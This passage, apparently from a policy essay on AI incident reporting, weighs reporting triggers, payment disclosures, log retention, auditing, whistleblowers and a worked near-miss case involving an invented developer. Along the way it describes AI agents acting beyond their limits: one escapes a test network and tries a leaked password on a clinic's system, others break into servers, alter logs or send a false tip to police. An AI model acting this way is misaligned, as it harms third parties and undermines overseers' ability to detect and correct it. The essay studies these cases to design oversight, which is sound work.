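- An agent switches off or alters a log.

The visa applications and the agents' posts on the German wiki would meet the third condition, and the break-in at Hugging Face would meet at least two. Like California's hard-braking rule for driverless cars, the list depends little on opinions about what might have happened.

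The rule's weak point is the word "approved", because a company that approved the whole internet for every test would never have an unapproved connection to report. The rule would therefore have to require operators to write down an agent's permitted systems in advance and justify very wide permissions. The federal guidance already recommends strict lists of permitted addresses where possible.

There is evidence that companies change what they report when the conditions that trigger a report are vague or have loopholes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting systems in nine American industries, describes a study by Aniket Kesari of state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from the duty to report. Companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the key, which made the encryption useless.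 In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

In September 2026, the think tank GovAI made seven proposals for AI incident reporting. Two of them would extend mandatory reporting to near-misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Both are relevant to Birch's break-in, which happened during a test. None of the seven addresses who pays for a failure, which is a gap if developers are settling failures privately.

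### Quarterly reports of payments

A reporting rule based on agents' logs misses failures that customers notice first, such as wrong refunds an agent made with full permission. The developer can settle these privately under its warranty, without any insurer hearing about them.

A developer could report its warranty, indemnity and settlement payments every quarter, much as American carmakers report claims. The report would give the number of payments, their causes and the amount of business covered. If Birch handled 3 million tasks each quarter and paid 12 claims in one quarter and 30 in the next, its rate would rise from 4 per million to 10, and a regulator could ask why.

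The totals should include refunds, credits and discounts, because companies can also pay in these ways. They should also include claims the developer refused, because the Texas employers who left workers' compensation denied far more claims afterwards. For the furniture maker whose agent sent $4 million to thieves, the entry should record the $4 million as well as the $60,000 loss.

Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements to keep product defects from the public. A legislature could make confidentiality clauses unenforceable when a customer or victim wants to speak to a regulator.

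Collecting the figures should take little extra work, because a company's accountants already record what it pays. Publishing each settlement would show the next claimant what to demand, which would make later settlements more expensive. The regulator could instead see the individual payments and publish only totals, listing copyright claims separately so that a large settlement with a publisher didn't hide a rise in payments for agent errors. Even a complete list of payments would leave out near-misses that caused no loss, so it can't replace the trigger.

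### Permission to bear one's own risk

Letting an outsider inspect the self-insured company's records would also weaken premise 2. American states have long done this with employers that pay their own workers' compensation claims.

In California, a private employer needs the state's consent to self-insure. Under the Labor Code, it must file an annual report and provide security for future payments, in an amount that depends on an actuary's estimate of its losses. The state must audit every such employer within a three-year cycle to check whether the employer has estimated its future liabilities properly. The state can withdraw consent for good cause after a hearing, for example if the employer handles claims dishonestly.

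An equivalent rule for AI could allow a developer to bear its own risk only if it kept a loss record that auditors could inspect. The record would need to include near-misses, which California's auditors have no reason to look for because an injury that didn't happen creates no liability. A security deposit that rises with expected losses could undermine the record, because the developer would save money by recording fewer problems.

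The bigger obstacle is that AI developers generally don't have to buy insurance, so they don't need permission to go without it. California can refuse to let employers self-insure because they must otherwise buy insurance. A legislature would first have to require AI developers to insure, as Trout proposed for catastrophes. Even then, refusing permission would amount to closing a developer down, because nobody sells the insurance it would need. I expect regulators would very rarely use that power, so requiring a larger deposit is a more believable threat.

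Kolt and colleagues suggested something similar to a deposit, which developers pay up front and get back gradually for reporting in good faith. Suppose Birch paid in $10 million and got back $2 million a year. At first, a 3% chance of discovery would be enough to make it report. By the fifth year, only $2 million would be left at stake, and the chance would have to be above 15%. Birch would have to keep topping up the deposit for it to keep working.

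### Protecting reports without hiding evidence

Premise 3, that silence saves money, is strongest when a report could help someone sue. Suppose Birch's report raised the chance of a successful $50 million claim from 2% to 3%. Reporting would then cost $0.8 million instead of $0.3 million, so under a $1 million fine Birch would report only if the chance of discovery were above 80%. Hoefer notes that a candid report could be just as useful to a prosecutor.

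Keeping the report out of court would bring the cost back to $0.3 million. But the $0.5 million Birch saved would come out of what injured patients receive on average, so they would be paying for what the regulator learned.

Legislators can reduce that loss by keeping the report out of court while letting plaintiffs use the facts. American law does this for aviation accidents. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's final report in a suit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. Under a similar rule in the hospital case, patients could obtain the agent's log from Birch but couldn't use Birch's analysis of its mistakes in court.

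Patients can't ask for a log if they don't know anything happened, so the protection should apply only to a developer that has told the people affected. Birch would have to tell the payroll company about the break-in and would probably pay the company's $40,000 cleanup bill, which seems fair in return for the protection.

It is uncertain how much protection increases reporting. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of lawsuits, though the survey measured only intentions. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential near-miss system modeled on NASA's system for aviation, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined. Protection made reporting less risky, but the railroads still had little to gain from it.

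Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely and few employees belong to unions, which help run some aviation programmes. GovAI recommends piloting legal protection, which makes sense while nobody knows how AI developers would respond.

### Logs, auditors and staff

Even a $10 million fine for failing to report a near-miss achieves nothing if the regulator has no chance of finding out about it, and the developer often holds the only record. The law can make discovery more likely by requiring developers to keep these records and letting outsiders see them.

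EU rules for high-risk AI systems require companies to keep logs for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, warns that this may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. It adds that the rules don't specify that logs must show an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or the work it delegated to other agents. The paper is about agents that outsiders attack, but the same problem affects agents that misbehave unprompted. Anthropic took about seven months to notice its fourth break-in, by which time a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the records of it.

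GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, which would have helped the administrator who was deleting strange posts from the German wiki.

If monitoring software flags events automatically, an auditor can read a random sample of them, say 5%. A company that hides one near-miss then has a 5% chance of getting caught, so the fine would have to exceed $6 million to make reporting worthwhile. If the company hides 20, the chance that the auditor finds at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If finding one led to a search that uncovered the rest, a fine of about $0.5 million for each would be enough to make reporting all 20 worthwhile. Sampling therefore works well against a company that routinely hides near-misses, but poorly against one that hides only its most embarrassing near-miss.

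Employees are more likely than outsiders to know about a near-miss. The California working group that Governor Newsom commissioned in 2024 recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside evaluators (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). Suppose there is a 10% chance that an employee reports the event, a 5% chance that an auditor finds it and a 5% chance that outside researchers do. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 19%. A fine of about $1.6 million would then be enough to offset the incentive to stay silent.

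Different channels also pick up different events. Wei and Heim describe the Federal Aviation Administration's records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. One system supplied most of the reports, but air traffic staff supplied 7% and added information to another 7%.

Staff reports should probably not go to the body that issues fines. Wei and Heim found that few systems in the nine industries both punished companies and helped them learn, because people are reluctant to confide in an agency that might fine them. A regulator could receive the mandatory reports, and a body without enforcement powers could receive the voluntary ones, as NASA does for aviation. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, also favoured a mixed system.

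Besides the auditors' fees, these measures would create privacy and security risks. Two years of logs from an agent that works in hospitals would contain a great deal of private information, and the experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted worried about leaks and about attacks on the reporting system itself.

### Trivial reports and trade secrets

Most near-misses are minor. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for the leading AI developers, warns that people often confuse incident reporting with information sharing and emergency response, which can lead to rules too broad to act on.

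Reporting rules should require different reports for different events. A developer could report each event that reached somebody else's system and submit only a quarterly count of the attempts its own safeguards stopped. Under the invented rate used earlier, Anthropic would have filed four forms and one table counting about 48,000 events, instead of 48,000 forms. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports and would let companies combine and anonymise them.

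The history of the FDA's summary reports for medical devices shows how summary reporting can go wrong. The counts should be public, and auditors should sample events from the table, since a company could otherwise hide an alarming event there. Developers should also be able to file everything in one place. American companies that suffer cyberattacks face at least 45 reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies, according to Wei and Heim.

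Trade secrets are a more serious concern for AI developers than for the power companies that share near-misses through INPO. But a report that an agent used an old password to reach an outside server reveals almost nothing about how the company trained the model. Details of how an attack works can be more sensitive, mainly because criminals could copy it. Regulators could withhold them until the flaw is fixed, as security researchers do.

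Confidentiality can also go too far. Arnold and Llerena argue that information is of little use if it stays in a state agency with limited authority, and they want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies. A regulator could tell every developer about a dangerous server setting without naming the company that found it.

### A duty that discourages looking

The strongest objection to these duties comes from Polinsky and Shavell's (2012) model of product risks, in which a company that must publish whatever it learns has a reason to learn less. A fine for hiding known near-misses doesn't help, because a company can avoid it by not looking for near-misses.

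This wouldn't stop Birch from investigating the hospital fault. Finding and fixing it cost $0.2 million and avoided an expected loss of $1.5 million, so Birch would still gain $1 million after paying $0.3 million to report it. But suppose the fault mainly endangered strangers, and fixing it was worth only $0.4 million to Birch. Investigating would then gain Birch $0.2 million without a reporting duty but lose it $0.1 million with one, so under the duty it wouldn't investigate. The duty would therefore leave Birch knowing less about risks that fall mainly on other people.

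Lowering the cost of reporting to less than $0.2 million would solve the problem in this example. A more general solution is to require companies to look for near-misses, which is why Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for risk assessments. These could specify which agents the company must monitor and how soon someone must review an alert.

The deadline could also start when the log records an event instead of when an employee notices it. One of Anthropic's models sent its false murder tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October, according to Hoefer. Anthropic might well have met a deadline of 15 days from discovery. It would probably have missed a deadline of 60 days from the event, but that deadline would have given it a reason to search its logs sooner.

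That would be harsh on a company that searched carefully but missed one event among millions. A regulator could reduce the fine for voluntary late reports, in line with Kaplow and Shavell's model, and keep the full fine for companies that saw the alert and said nothing.

### One near-miss under two duties

Suppose Birch is testing a model's coding ability on a closed network. A badly configured server lets the model reach the internet, where it finds a password in an old public file and tries it on a clinic's booking system. The password expired a month ago, so the login fails. The model gives up and finishes its task.

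| | Weak duty | Strong duty |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or enormous financial loss | Unapproved connection, or use of a password the operator didn't supply |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 60 days from the event |
| Logs | Birch decides how long to keep them | Two years, open to an auditor |
| Chance of discovery | 1% | 19% |
| Fine for silence | None, because the event doesn't qualify | $10 million |
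| Average cost of silence | $0 | $1.9 million |
| Cost of reporting | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |

Under the weak duty, an engineer repairs the server and closes the ticket as "test network misconfigured", which is an accurate description. Birch has no duty to tell anyone about the clinic. Widening the duty to cover more incidents would change little by itself, because a 1% chance of a $1 million fine costs only $10,000 on average.

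Under the strong duty, Birch files a form with the date, the model, the address it contacted and the password it tried. The clinic learns that one of its old passwords is in a public file. The regulator asks other developers whether their test networks use the same server setting, as Alder's insurer would have asked its other clients. Birch would have to report the fault even if it had insurance, because the trigger doesn't depend on who would have paid.

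The strong duty still depends on the log. If the misconfigured server also failed to record the model's connections, Birch might never learn what had happened. The only trace would be a failed login on the clinic's system from an address nobody there recognised.
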